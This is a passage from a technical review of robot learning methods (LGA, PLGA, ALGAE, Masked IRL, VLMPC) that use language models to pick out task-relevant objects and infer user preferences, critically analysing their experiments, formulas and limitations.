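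The 18 participants came from the community around MIT and received $30 each. They all wrote lists under two conditions, and half of them started with each. In one condition, they typed the acceptable object types and colours into a file and could copy from the full lists. In the other, the file already contained GPT-4's answers, which they could edit or leave alone. Peng and colleagues call the version with human corrections LGA-HILL, for "human in the loop".

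Policies trained with a list of relevant objects succeeded more often than policies trained without one at every number of demonstrations, whether the list came from people, GPT-4 or both. One of the policies without a list did worse even though it received a segmentation mask, which presumably outlined all the objects, as well as the image. This suggests that the gain came from singling out the relevant objects. The paper reports that GPT-4's lists worked about as well as the ones people wrote. Both methods that used GPT-4 took significantly less of the user's time than writing the list by hand (p < 0.001).

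The time saving depends heavily on what the participants had to do by hand. For "bring me the heart", any colour will do, so a complete answer lists all 81 colours and textures. Participants probably spent much of their time copying entries, and an "any colour" button would have saved much of that time. A click like the one Kim and colleagues used would be faster still, but it would cover only one scene, whereas a list covers every scene the robot meets. The study shows that GPT-4 is faster than a slow way of writing a list, but not that it is faster than every way of asking the user.

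### Where GPT-4 and the researchers disagreed

The paper prints both GPT-4's lists and the researchers' true sets for eight of the nine pick-and-place scenarios, so we can compare them directly:

| "Bring me…" | Object types | Colours and textures |
|---|---|---|
| the red heart | same | GPT-4 added red swirl |
| the heart | same | same |
| the tiger-colored object | same | same |
| a letter from the word "letter" | same | same |
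| a consonant with a warm color | same | GPT-4 left out tiger, magma, brick, wooden, tiles, rainbow and many two-colour patterns |
| a vowel with multiple colors | same | GPT-4 left out tiles, plastic, three swirls and a paisley, and added yellow, dark yellow and dark green |
| something to drink water out of | GPT-4 left out the pan | same |
| something from a typical kitchen | same | same |

GPT-4's answers on object types matched the researchers' in seven of the eight tasks. It did worse on colours, and some of its answers contradict one another. For the warm consonant, it accepted dark red stripes combined with yellow, green or blue, but not with purple. Answering each question separately makes such inconsistency likely, since nothing forces similar candidates to get similar answers. GPT-4 also had only the names of the textures, while the participants saw pictures, which make it easier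 to judge whether a texture like "magma" contains a warm colour.

Some of these are plain mistakes by the model, such as counting yellow as multiple colours. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these mistakes are weak evidence of what current models would do. For the red heart, the researchers probably made the mistake by forgetting to include red swirl, since their set contains dark red swirl.

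The disagreement over the pan is more interesting. If the test scenes used the bowl, the container and the pan equally often, about a third of them required the robot to fetch a pan, which it had never practised with and which its mask left blank. But few people drink water from a pan, so GPT-4's answer is arguably the more natural reading of the instruction. The researchers' set better fits "something that can hold water", a phrase the paper uses elsewhere for the same three objects. A better language model wouldn't resolve this, because the right answer depends on what the user meant.

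A participant who deliberately left out the pan would also have produced a robot that failed those tests, even if it did exactly what that participant wanted. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the true set of relevant objects has to come from the end user. Their success rates therefore measure agreement with three researchers. That agreement is a reasonable substitute for the user's judgment when the instruction is "the red heart", but a poor one when people interpret the instruction differently.

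The tests were also much better at detecting omissions than false inclusions. An omission causes trouble whenever the omitted object is the target, but wrongly accepting plain yellow vowels causes trouble only if one appears beside the real target, so that the mask marks both. If the software drew distractors evenly from all combinations, the chance that a given distractor was an A or an E in one of the three wrongly accepted colours was 6 in 2,349, or about 1 in 390. A policy could therefore score well despite those errors. False inclusions would cause trouble more often in a kitchen, where similar things tend to be kept together and a bowl is far more likely to have another bowl beside it than if objects were placed at random.

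### Correcting the model's list

LGA-HILL, which lets people correct the language model's list, succeeded about as often as LGA without corrections. Peng and colleagues still recommend LGA-HILL when a decision has high stakes or the robot has to suit an individual's preferences. In the workshop version, they also recommended it where the language model might reproduce social biases or where automation carries other safety risks, so that people can check the list before the robot uses it.

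The similar success rates don't show that checking is unnecessary. GPT-4's lists may have needed few corrections, or the participants may have left errors in place. The instructions allowed them to accept the answers unchanged, and the paper doesn't report how many entries they edited. A useful correction to one task would also have little effect on an average over all the tasks. If adding the pan raised success on that task from two thirds to 100%, the average over just the nine pick-and-place tasks would rise by less than 4 percentage points.

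This design was also unlikely to show the main benefit of asking the user. The test scenes followed the researchers' standards, so a correction could raise the measured success rate only if it moved the list closer to the researchers' set. A participant might have improved the list by their own standards, say by removing an object they would never want, without raising that rate.

LGA-HILL also relies on the user noticing when something is missing from a list that otherwise looks sensible. One task in the study was to bring a letter and, if there were several, the one earliest in the alphabet. GPT-4 accepted A, E, G, M, R and T but left out V, presumably because V comes after the others. V would still be the right letter if it were the only one on the table. Even a perfect list can't fully express this instruction, because whether a letter is relevant depends on which others are present,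 and a fixed list of types marks every letter as relevant.

Checking the list also doesn't help with wishes that neither the instruction nor the list mentions. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) later had the language model infer hidden preferences.

### New colours, extra objects and unfamiliar words

A policy trained only on red hearts may fail to pick up a pink one, because it has learned to rely on the colour. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained policies for four scenarios on 50 demonstrations with a limited range of colours, then tested them with different colours or another distractor. In the workshop version, the hearts were red, green or blue in training and yellow, tiger-patterned or rainbow in testing. In both versions of the study, LGA succeeded more often than an ordinary policy trained on the image and the instruction.

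This result is close to guaranteed for a policy that sees only the mask. A pink heart and a red heart of the same shape produce identical masks if GPT-4 accepts both colours and the outlines are accurate. The simulator supplied perfect outlines. An added distractor doesn't appear in the mask unless it is on the list. The experiment confirms that a correct selection protects the policy from irrelevant changes, but it doesn't show how the policy performs when the selection or the outlines are wrong.

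A variant of LGA that gave the policy an encoding of GPT-4's written list instead of a mask did worse. A policy that receives the word "heart" still has to find the heart in the image. The result resembles what Lee and colleagues found with tinted cups, where the VLA needed both the words and the visual mark.

Tests with unfamiliar instructions show more of what GPT-4 contributes. In the workshop version, every training scene contained either a bowl or a star, so a policy could ignore the instruction and succeed by picking up whatever was there. The test scenes contained both, and one instruction was new: "Bring me something I can find in a typical kitchen." GPT-4 should select the bowl, and the mask then shows a single object, as in training. The 2024 study tested the same idea with fruit, food containers and utensils, and LGA again did better than the ordinary policy.

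Having a language model list the relevant objects only works if the instruction narrows the choice to one object. If the scene contains a tomato and an apple and the user asks for a fruit, a correct list includes both, and the policy has to pick one without any information about which the user would prefer.

### Targets and obstacles in the same mask

In the sweeping scenarios, the relevant objects include something the robot must avoid. For "sweep the block without touching the pan", the researchers' set contains several kinds of block and the pan. The mask marks all of them with ones, so it doesn't distinguish the object to push from the one to avoid.

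In the desk example, the mug and the laptop could both have a weight of 1 because their goal positions showed which one should move. A binary mask is like those weights without the goal positions. Peng and colleagues mention in a footnote that graded cost maps, which could highlight areas to avoid, may be worth trying.

Their robots could still learn to sweep, because each scenario had its own policy. If every demonstration pushes a block and avoids a pan, a network can learn the two roles from their outlines. The difficulty appears when one policy has to follow different instructions. Let $\ell_1$ be "sweep the block without touching the pan" and $\ell_2$ be "sweep the pan without touching the block". Both instructions make the same objects relevant, so for any scene $s$

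$$\hat f(s, \ell_1) = \hat f(s, \ell_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(\hat f(s, \ell_1)) = \pi(\hat f(s, \ell_2))$$

The robot does the same thing for both users, so at least one of them gets the wrong result. More demonstrations don't help. When identical inputs are paired equally often with two different actions, the squared-error loss is lowest at the average of the two, which may be a movement towards the empty space between the block and the pan. Adding the camera image doesn't help either, because it is also the same in both cases. The policy needs the instruction or a mask that shows what each object is for.

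It is also unclear how reliably GPT-4 listed the obstacles. The general part of the prompt mentions "task-relevant objects", but the question GPT-4 answers for each candidate is about "the target object". For a pan that the robot must avoid, the literal answer is no. Leaving out the pan is a worse error than confusing its role, because a policy that sees only the mask would not see the pan at all.

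Later work separates relevance from role in different ways. Peng, Li and colleagues, in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, treat finding the relevant features as one problem and working out how they should affect the robot's reward as another. The system in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) selects objects without querying a language model about each one. It represents each action as a symbolic operator and counts an object as relevant if the action changes the object's symbolic state. The skill for placing a block on a platform, for example, receives only the block and the platform. This rule works for targets but leaves out obstacles, because the action should not change them.

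### Captions on a real robot

Peng and colleagues also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with a gripper. It had to bring fruit to a person and throw a drink into a recycling bin, with objects such as brushes and drills also on the table. They recorded one demonstration of each task and then changed the scene, for instance by replacing a soda can with a water bottle. Without a simulator to supply the outlines and names, they used the segmentation model Segment Anything to outline the objects and the detector Detic to label them.

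The paper reports that Spot completed both tasks consistently but doesn't give the number of trials. Most of the failures occurred because the software outlined an object but captioned it poorly. If it labeled a water bottle "cylinder", for example, GPT-4 would have little reason to include the bottle for the task "throw away drink", and would omit it despite reasoning correctly about the text it received. Unlike VLM-Focus, a later planning system, LGA has no step for restoring an omitted object after a failure.

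These failures occur because LGA's software has to describe the objects before the language model decides which ones matter. MOO's detector instead searches for an object the user has named. If LGA's description leaves out the relevant property, the omission can't be repaired later. Some properties, such as relative position, are also hard to put into words, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. MIT News' *Natural language boosts LLM performance in coding, planning, and robotics* reports that they were considering adding visual interfaces for this reason.

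### What later systems changed

Later systems still select what is relevant to the task but rely less on a mask alone. Live Science's *Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot can now 'play fetch'* describes Clio, which maps a scene with the robot's own cameras and identifies the parts most relevant to a spoken task.

*ResCue* (2026) describes a policy that receives a mask of the target and features from the colour image. The image supplies what the mask leaves out, including the object's details and where it should go. Across 15 simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 40.7% for π0, a pretrained VLA that has to infer the target from the image and the instruction. On three tasks where the instruction determined which of two candidates to use, success was lower, at 26.0% compared with 17.3% for π0. An explicit mask seems to help, but these rates combine choosing the object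 with manipulating it, so they don't measure how often the robot chose correctly.

*Vision-Language Grounded Task-Context-Aware Imitation Learning for Robotic Disassembly* (2026) trains a policy to connect the instruction to an object on its own, using counterfactual supervision and a cross-attention mechanism that links the words to the image. Without these components, the policy sometimes moved between the objects, much as expected from the averaging argument, and sometimes performed the commanded motion on the wrong object. LGA can also choose the wrong object, but it produces a list that the user can read and correct before the robot moves.

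## When the instruction omits something the user cares about

A user teaches a robot to throw away a can by steering it through the task. The user steers straight across a shirt on the floor to reach the bin, but steers around a drill. The instruction is "throw away the can" both times. LGA's mask includes only the objects that GPT-4 considers relevant to the instruction, so it leaves out the drill. The policy is therefore trained on two different paths for the same mask, and it can't learn when to take the detour. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (PLGA), Peng and colleagues try to recover the missing information from the user's behaviour.

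The drill matters because this user wants the robot to keep away from electronics, a preference that isn't in the image or the instruction. Someone else could give the same instruction in the same room and be happy for the robot to step over the drill, and a system that receives only the image and the instruction can't tell the two users apart. A better captioner could have fixed the problem when Spot's software labelled a water bottle "cylinder", but better vision would not help here, where the captions can be perfect and GPT-4 can be right that the task itself doesn't require a drill.

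### The preference as a third input

PLGA adds the preference to the function that produces the mask:

$$\hat s = \hat f(s, \ell, \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the camera image, $\ell$ is the instruction, $\hat s$ is the mask and $\theta$ is the user's preference, which PLGA expresses as a phrase such as "avoid electronics". The robot isn't given $\theta$, so in principle the software should consider every preference the user might have and weight each by its probability:

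$$P(\hat s \mid s, \ell) = \sum_{\theta} P(\hat s \mid s, \ell, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid s, \ell)$$

PLGA doesn't compute this sum. It finds the single most likely preference, $\hat\theta$, and builds the mask as if that preference were certain.

The shortcut can change which objects go in the mask. Suppose a hammer is on the floor, and the probabilities are 48% that the user avoids electronics, 42% that they avoid hard objects and 10% that they avoid anything the robot could trip over. The hammer matters under the second and third preferences, so the full sum gives a 52% chance that it belongs in the mask. PLGA uses only the most likely preference, "avoid electronics", and leaves the hammer out.

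### From a change in behaviour to a preference

PLGA looks for moments when the user's behaviour changed and the current mask can't explain why:

1. The software takes two demonstrations of the same instruction and measures the distance between their trajectories. In the simulated experiments, a distance above 0.2 counted as a difference.
2. It computes LGA's masks for the two starting scenes. If the trajectories differ but the masks are identical, it assumes that a hidden preference caused the difference.
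3. It sends GPT-4 a list of what the two scenes have in common and what appears in only one of them. The prompt asks which preferences could explain the change in behaviour, with a confidence score for each and a total of 1.
4. If the scores clearly favour one preference, the software adopts it. Otherwise it asks the user to describe the preference in words.

GPT-4 then chooses the relevant objects again, using both the instruction and the preference. For "avoid electronics", it should include the drill, and the policy can learn from the demonstrations to go around whatever the mask marks there. GPT-4 should also include a laptop, even if no demonstration contained one.

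The prompt to GPT-4 indicates that the user's path changed but not how, so it would be identical if the user had steered towards the drill instead of away from it. Peng and colleagues left out the movements because movements are hard to describe in text, and they list the omission as a limitation.

### When the robot asks the user

PLGA decides whether to ask by computing the entropy of GPT-4's confidence scores, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

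$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the score of the $i$-th preference on the list. Peng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0, so the software asks the user unless the entropy is below that. They don't give the base of the logarithm, and for some lists the base determines whether the robot asks:

| GPT-4's scores | Entropy, natural log | Entropy, base 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.92 | accepts the first preference |
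| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | asks only with base 2 |
| 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.37 | asks only with base 2 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 | asks |

With natural logarithms, a list of two preferences can never lead to a question, even when GPT-4 rates them equally likely.

Entropy also depends on how GPT-4 words its list. If it splits its confidence evenly among "avoid electronics", "avoid electrical devices", "protect gadgets" and "keep away from appliances", the entropy is as high as it would be for four unrelated guesses, and the robot asks a needless question. The rule also ignores how much harm a mistake could do. A 10% chance that the user cares about the laptop may justify a question when the robot is carrying a full cup of coffee.

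### Tests in simulation and with users

Peng and colleagues first tested PLGA without letting it query the user, using preferences they expected GPT-4 to guess. They built nine scenarios on the VIMA tabletop, this time with 48 object types and 17 colours and textures. The unstated preference concerned what to pick up in three scenarios (such as a ripe tomato), where to put an object in another three (such as on a stable surface), and which obstacles to avoid while sweeping in the last three (such as a hot stove). A scripted demonstrator gave 20 demonstrations per scenario, 10 with the decisive feature in the scene and 10 without it. The demonstrations covered only part of each preference (red tomatoes but not dark red ones, for example), while the five test scenes came from the full range.

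Policies trained with PLGA tended to succeed more often than those trained with LGA or directly on the image and instruction, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so PLGA probably does help, although five test scenes are too few to show by how much. The paper also doesn't report how often GPT-4 named the right preference, which would have tested the inference more directly.

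The second experiment used personal preferences that GPT-4 was unlikely to guess: a favourite food, a preferred dish and a kind of object to avoid. Entropy was higher for these tasks than for the earlier ones, which involved common preferences (p = 0.005). Peng and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.0 from these results and did not test it on new tasks. They also did not test whether entropy is higher when GPT-4's guess is wrong than when it is right, which is necessary for it to be a good trigger for questions.

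Twelve people aged 18 to 29 then took part in a user study. They read short background stories, such as one about expecting dinner guests, and expressed their preferences both by describing what they wanted in words (PLGA) and by correcting GPT-4's list of relevant objects and colours (LGA). They rated PLGA as less mentally and physically demanding, with even larger differences in effort, frustration and feeling rushed (p < 0.001 for each). Peng and colleagues concede that this is unsurprising, since writing a sentence is easier than going through a long list. Participants' ratings of performance didn't differ significantly (p = 0.14), though 12 people are too few to establish that the two methods are equally good.

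To test the resulting policies, the researchers treated the participants' lists as the correct answers, which is a better standard than the researchers' own lists in the LGA study. Policies based on the participants' own descriptions succeeded significantly more often than LGA without user input, which the paper calls the strongest competitor. One of the weaker competitors was PLGA with GPT-4's best guess in place of the user's description, so for preferences this personal, guessing apparently worked no better than ignoring the preference.

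That is a good argument for asking. However, the researchers asked every participant in the PLGA condition for a preference, so the study measures the value of the answers, not whether the entropy rule triggers questions at the right time.

### Spot and the laptop

Peng and colleagues also ran PLGA on Spot with two preferences. The first was to use a recycling bin if there was one and the ordinary bin otherwise, which they demonstrated with a soda can and tested with a water bottle. The second was to avoid electronics. The demonstrated paths crossed a shirt but went around a drill, and in the tests Spot had to go around a laptop and walk across a pair of trousers.

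They report that Spot completed both tasks consistently but give no success rates. Most failures came from poor captions, as with LGA. The laptop is the most interesting case because none of the demonstrations included one. Presumably the preference GPT-4 inferred from the drill was broad enough to cover the laptop.

Spot's successful detour around a laptop doesn't show that it inferred the right preference. A user who goes around a drill but not a shirt might be avoiding electronics, hard objects, expensive objects or tools, and any of the first three would also predict the detour. A hammer would have been more informative, since a user who avoids only electronics would let the robot step over it.

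PLGA therefore depends heavily on a revealing pair of demonstrations. In the simulations, the researchers guaranteed one by including the decisive feature in exactly half of the demonstrations. A user at home might never demonstrate the task with a drill on the floor, or the drill might be lying next to a puddle. The software also requires identical masks for the two scenes. The simulator makes this easy by placing target objects in one of three fixed positions, but in a home the can would rarely be in exactly the same place twice.

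GPT-4 can also make the opposite mistake and infer a preference the user doesn't have. The trajectories may differ only because the user steered badly in one demonstration. The prompt assumes that a preference caused the difference, so GPT-4 will probably supply a plausible one.

### Comparing a demonstration with a computed path

Later systems don't need a matching pair because they compare a demonstration with a trajectory that the software computes. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (ALGAE), a follow-up by Peng and colleagues, uses the best trajectory under the robot's current objective. A language model receives both trajectories in full, proposes one feature that explains the difference, such as the distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute that feature. The software then fits a weight for the feature to the demonstrations and plans a new trajectory.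 If the new trajectory still differs too much from the demonstration, the cycle repeats.

ALGAE therefore checks GPT-4o's explanation against what the user did, which PLGA does not do. In a simulated task in which an arm carries coffee, ALGAE scored 0.93 with the laptop in a new position, where 0 is the worst trajectory and 1 is the best. A language model that proposed features without seeing a demonstration scored 0.54. When the unstated preference concerned the distance to a person, ALGAE scored 0.53 and the language model scored 0.50, so the demonstration made almost no difference. In simulation, the true features determined when the check stopped, but a real user would have to judge that. Peng and colleagues note that ALGAE works only when the language model's assumptions agree with the desired behaviour, so it would struggle with an unusual preference.

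*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies instructions that state only part of a preference. The user says "stay away" without saying from what, and demonstrates a path for a robot arm carrying a mug. GPT-5 compares this path with the shortest one and completes the instruction, for example as "stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant.

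They also changed how the robot uses those marks. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero, much as LGA and PLGA blank out pixels, destroys information whenever the language model makes a mistake. Their method keeps all the numbers and adds a penalty during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}\left(1 - m^{(j)}\right)\left| r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\right|$$

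Here $r$ is the learned reward, $m^{(j)}$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if not, and $s^{(j)}$ is the scene with random noise added to that number. The penalty discourages a reward that depends on anything marked irrelevant, but the demonstrations can outweigh it. With GPT-4o's imperfect masks, zeroing performed poorly, but the softer penalty still did better than a method that received the instruction without a mask.

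GPT-5 recovered the full instruction in 76.4% of cases. Guessing would succeed about a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time when the user named the object but not whether to approach or avoid it. The completed instructions also changed the kinds of mistake in the masks:

| Instruction | Marked entries that were relevant | Relevant entries that were marked |
|---|---|---|
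| Incomplete | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Complete from the start | 79% | 100% |

Given only "stay away", GPT-4o marked many objects as relevant that weren't. Completing the instruction removed a good share of these false inclusions and may have added a few omissions, though that increase is within the margin of error. The tests of the trained rewards somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Hwang and colleagues trained the rewards on the most accurate of five rounds of completions. A real system couldn't pick that round without already knowing what the user meant. The method also doesn't estimate its own uncertainty and never asks the user.

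### A preference the user fails to demonstrate

All these methods rely on the preference affecting the demonstration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, examine what happens when it doesn't. A user who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass close to a laptop in one demonstration and far from it in the next, even though the distance matters to them. They model this by giving each feature two numbers:

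$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures feature $i$ along the trajectory $\tau$, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight $\theta_i$ is how much the user cares about the feature, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they acted on it during the demonstrations. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the probability. If the product is zero for the laptop feature, the user may not care about the laptop or may not have paid attention to it, and more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which.

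PLGA handles this case badly. If the user steers the same way with or without the laptop, PLGA finds no change in behaviour, so it neither infers a preference nor asks about one. Merker and colleagues instead have the robot ask about features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. The robot names the feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, the robot recovered the user's objective better with these requests than with random ones.

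*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) makes answering easier. The robot shows the user two trajectories that differ in the uncertain feature, and the user picks one.

Merker and colleagues use a language model to estimate which features are likely to matter before the robot asks the user anything, because asking about every object in the room would exhaust the user. This is sensible, but it adds a second step at which the model can miss an unusual preference. If the model rates the fruit bowl as irrelevant, the robot probably won't ask about it, even if the user steers erratically around it.

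A user can also correct the robot after watching it act. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that responds to the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by adding the laptop to the robot's objective, extending the concern to all electronics and removing a bowl that no longer matters. This works even for preferences that no demonstration revealed, but only after the user has seen the robot make a mistake. The extension to all electronics is also a guess, since someone worried about one expensive laptop may not want the robot to detour around a calculator.

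### Whether the confidence scores mean anything

PLGA decides whether to ask the user based on scores that GPT-4 makes up as part of its answer. Suppose the correct scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their entropy is above the threshold of 1.0 whether the logarithm is natural or base 2, so with these scores the robot asks. If GPT-4 is overconfident and gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is below 1.0, so the robot doesn't ask and adopts the wrong preference half the time.

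*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency, reports that language models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. One useful safeguard in PLGA's prompt is that the scores must sum to 1. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tested this kind of prompt on question answering. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For GPT-4.1 on open-ended questions, the error was 0.277 when the model gave one answer with a confidence score and 0.100 when it spread its confidence over all plausible answers. However, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a mathematics test on which a small model did worse with a distribution.

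Wang and colleagues also let the model assign some of its confidence to "None of the above". Without that option, GPT-4.1's error rose to 0.126, and that of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 0.331 to 0.501. PLGA's prompt has no such option. If GPT-4's guesses don't include the user's real preference, it still has to divide all its confidence among them, and it may favour one strongly enough that the robot doesn't ask. Adding the option, and asking the user whenever it scores highly, would be an easy improvement. The error figures come from questions with known answers, though, and a model that is well calibrated on those could still be poorly calibrated when guessing a stranger's habits.

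Some later systems fix the possible preferences in advance, so the model doesn't have to make an open-ended guess. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), the model reads several past demonstrations and the current instruction, then chooses a preference from a list. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses labelled demonstrations to train a model to recognise preferences about how to perform a task. On a real robot, the model labelled demonstrations of new tasks with 96.4% accuracy. A fixed list makes preferences easier to recognise, but the model can't identify one that isn't listed.

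### Stated preferences that the robot ignores

PLGA builds the preference into the mask. A simpler approach would be to add the preference to the instruction given to a VLA. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested this in simulation with preferences about movement, such as keeping away from a certain object. The VLA π0.5 completed 97.5% of these tasks but scored only 24.4% for satisfying the preference.

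Even that score is generous. Li and colleagues grade each successful run at 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and the two percentages imply an average grade of exactly 1/4. The simplest explanation is that almost every successful run received 1/4, not that a quarter of the runs fully respected the preference.

Training on demonstrations that follow stated preferences raised π0.5's satisfaction score from 38% to 82% in familiar scenes, across preferences about movement, technique and choice of object. When the researchers changed the layout of the scene but kept the tasks and preferences the same, the trained model scored 28%.

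## Selecting objects when the goal is an image and the robot plans by prediction

A goal image gives a model less information about which objects matter than even a vague instruction does. If the goal is a photograph of a desk, nothing in it marks the mug as the object the user wanted moved. *VLMPC* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to identify the relevant objects.

VLMPC accepts either a goal image or an instruction. It plans by predicting a short video for each candidate action sequence. A VLM helps sample the candidates and score the videos.

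### What the planner asks the VLM

At each step, the software sends the VLM the current camera image with the goal image or instruction, and asks it three things:

1. Which object should the robot interact with, and how? The answer includes a direction (+1, 0 or −1) for each axis of movement and rotation, and whether the gripper should be open or closed.
2. What is the next sub-goal, and which objects should the robot avoid? The sub-goal is usually the next object the robot has to reach. Zhao and colleagues call the objects to avoid "interference objects".
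3. Which of two planning costs should count at this step?

GPT-4V, a VLM that OpenAI released in 2023, selects the objects by naming them, and Qwen-VL, another VLM, grounds each one by drawing a box around it.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of an instruction to grasp a bottle and put it in a bowl while watching out for a cup. The bottle is the sub-goal until the robot holds it, then the bowl becomes the sub-goal, and the cup is an interference object throughout. The instruction specifies all three objects and their roles. If the user had instead supplied a photograph of the bottle in the bowl, GPT-4V would have had to infer that the cup was something to avoid.

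The first answer affects which plans the software considers. It draws the candidates from a normal distribution with mean

$$m = \alpha\, v + \beta\, h$$

Here $v$ is the movement the VLM suggested, $h$ is the average of the unused actions from the sequence chosen at the previous step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Zhao and colleagues added the second term because VLMs sometimes misread a scene. It reduces the effect of a mistake that lasts one step. But if GPT-4V makes the same mistake at every step, the earlier plans will tend to point the wrong way too, and the second term will reinforce the mistake.

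### How the answers enter the planning cost

The first of the two costs compares every predicted frame with the goal image, pixel by pixel:

$$C_P = \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{t+T} \lVert \hat O_\tau - G \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat O_\tau$ is the predicted frame at step $\tau$, $G$ is the goal image, and $T$ is the length of the plan. The cost is computed over the whole image and does not use the VLM's list of objects.

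The second, the VLM-assisted cost, depends entirely on the list. A tracker follows the boxes from the current image through each predicted video, and the software computes

$$C_{\text{VLM}} = \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{t+T} \Big( \lVert c(e_\tau) - c(s_\tau) \rVert_2 - \lVert c(e_\tau) - c(I_\tau) \rVert_2 \Big)$$

where $c$ is the centre of a box, $e$ is the gripper, $s$ is the sub-goal and $I$ is an interference object. A plan scores well if it brings the gripper close to the sub-goal and keeps it far from the interference object.

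This cost doesn't specify where the object the robot is moving should go. It decreases as the gripper approaches the bowl, whether or not the gripper holds the bottle. The VLM therefore has to keep the actions in the right order by naming the correct sub-goal at each step.

Subtracting a distance is also an odd way to protect an object. Suppose the mug is the sub-goal and the laptop, 100 pixels away in the image, is the interference object. With the gripper over the mug, one step adds 0 − 100 = −100 to the cost. With the gripper 60 pixels past the mug, on the side away from the laptop, one step adds 60 − 160 = −100, so overshooting the mug has the same cost as reaching it. Zhao and colleagues don't say how they combine several interference objects. If they subtract each distance, adding a glass right beside the laptop gives overshooting a lower cost than reaching the mug, at −260 compared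 with −200.

The formula also measures the gripper's position, not whether the laptop has moved. If a predicted video shows the arm knocking a cup away, the distance between gripper and cup grows, which lowers the cost for the rest of the video. The planner may still reject the plan, because the cost first rises as the gripper approaches the cup. In a simulated example from Zhao and colleagues, the robot had to push a flat block off a table with another block standing at the edge, and the formula correctly gave a higher cost to the plan that risked hitting the standing block.

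The VLM's third answer, which Zhao and colleagues call the VLM switcher, sets the balance between the two costs:

$$C = w_D\, C_P + (1 - w_D)\, C_{\text{VLM}}, \qquad w_D \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

GPT-4V decides which objects matter and whether that decision affects the scoring. When $w_D$ is 1, the planner scores the candidate videos by the whole image alone. When $w_D$ is 0.5, both costs count, but the formula doesn't rescale them, so the one that varies more between candidates has more influence.

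In the desk example, each setting of $w_D$ has a different weakness. Suppose GPT-4V correctly names the mug as the sub-goal but fails to list the laptop. With $w_D = 0$, a plan that shoves the laptop is not penalized for it. With $w_D = 0.5$, the plan is penalized somewhat, because the photograph shows the laptop where it stands now. But the same whole-image pixel cost also rewards the robot for moving the newspaper to its place in the photograph, which wrongly treats the newspaper as part of the goal.

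### Experiments and ablations

Zhao and colleagues tested VLMPC on a real arm with four tasks: grasping a towel, putting a banana in a bowl, turning on a lamp, and wiping up water with a towel while avoiding a bottle. They ran each task 30 times with the objects in random positions. They then removed or replaced one part of the system at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column averages the four tasks.

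| Version | Towel | Banana | Lamp | Water | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, goal image | 77 | 60 | 83 | 37 | 64 |
| Goal image, sampling without the VLM | 63 | 40 | 73 | 13 | 48 |
| Goal image, VLM-assisted cost only | 57 | 47 | 57 | 10 | 43 |
| Goal image, different video model | 33 | 23 | 47 | 7 | 28 |
| Goal image, pixel cost only | 27 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 22 |
| Full system, instruction | 73 | 47 | 87 | 23 | 58 |

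The ablations suggest that bad scoring hurts this kind of planner more than bad search. Removing the VLM from sampling, which leaves the search unguided, lowered performance by 17 percentage points. Keeping the guided search but scoring with pixels alone lowered it by 43. Liu and Ding's tests in simulated kitchens suggest the same. Neither result shows whether search or scoring caused any individual failure, and the drop with a different video model shows that prediction matters too.

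The pixel cost failed completely on the banana and water tasks. Zhao and colleagues observed that the robot moved straight toward the goal position and skipped the intermediate steps. The goal image shows the banana in the bowl, and moving the empty gripper to the bowl already makes the scene look more like that image.

The VLM-assisted cost did better alone, but still fell well short of the full system. Zhao and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the VLM sometimes locating the wrong sub-goal. They don't report how often this happened, or how often the full system chose the wrong object and recovered. The pixel cost probably helped the full system recover in some of these cases, because it doesn't depend on GPT-4V choosing correctly.

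GPT-4V may be worse at identifying the right objects from a goal image than from a written instruction, based on a comparison the paper doesn't make. Using the VLM-assisted cost alone, the robot succeeded in 51 of 120 trials with a goal image. With an instruction, it succeeded in 69 of 120, presumably using the same cost alone, since the pixel cost needs a goal image. If so, the main difference was the form of the goal, though the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. GPT-4V is also old by now, and a current VLM might close the gap.

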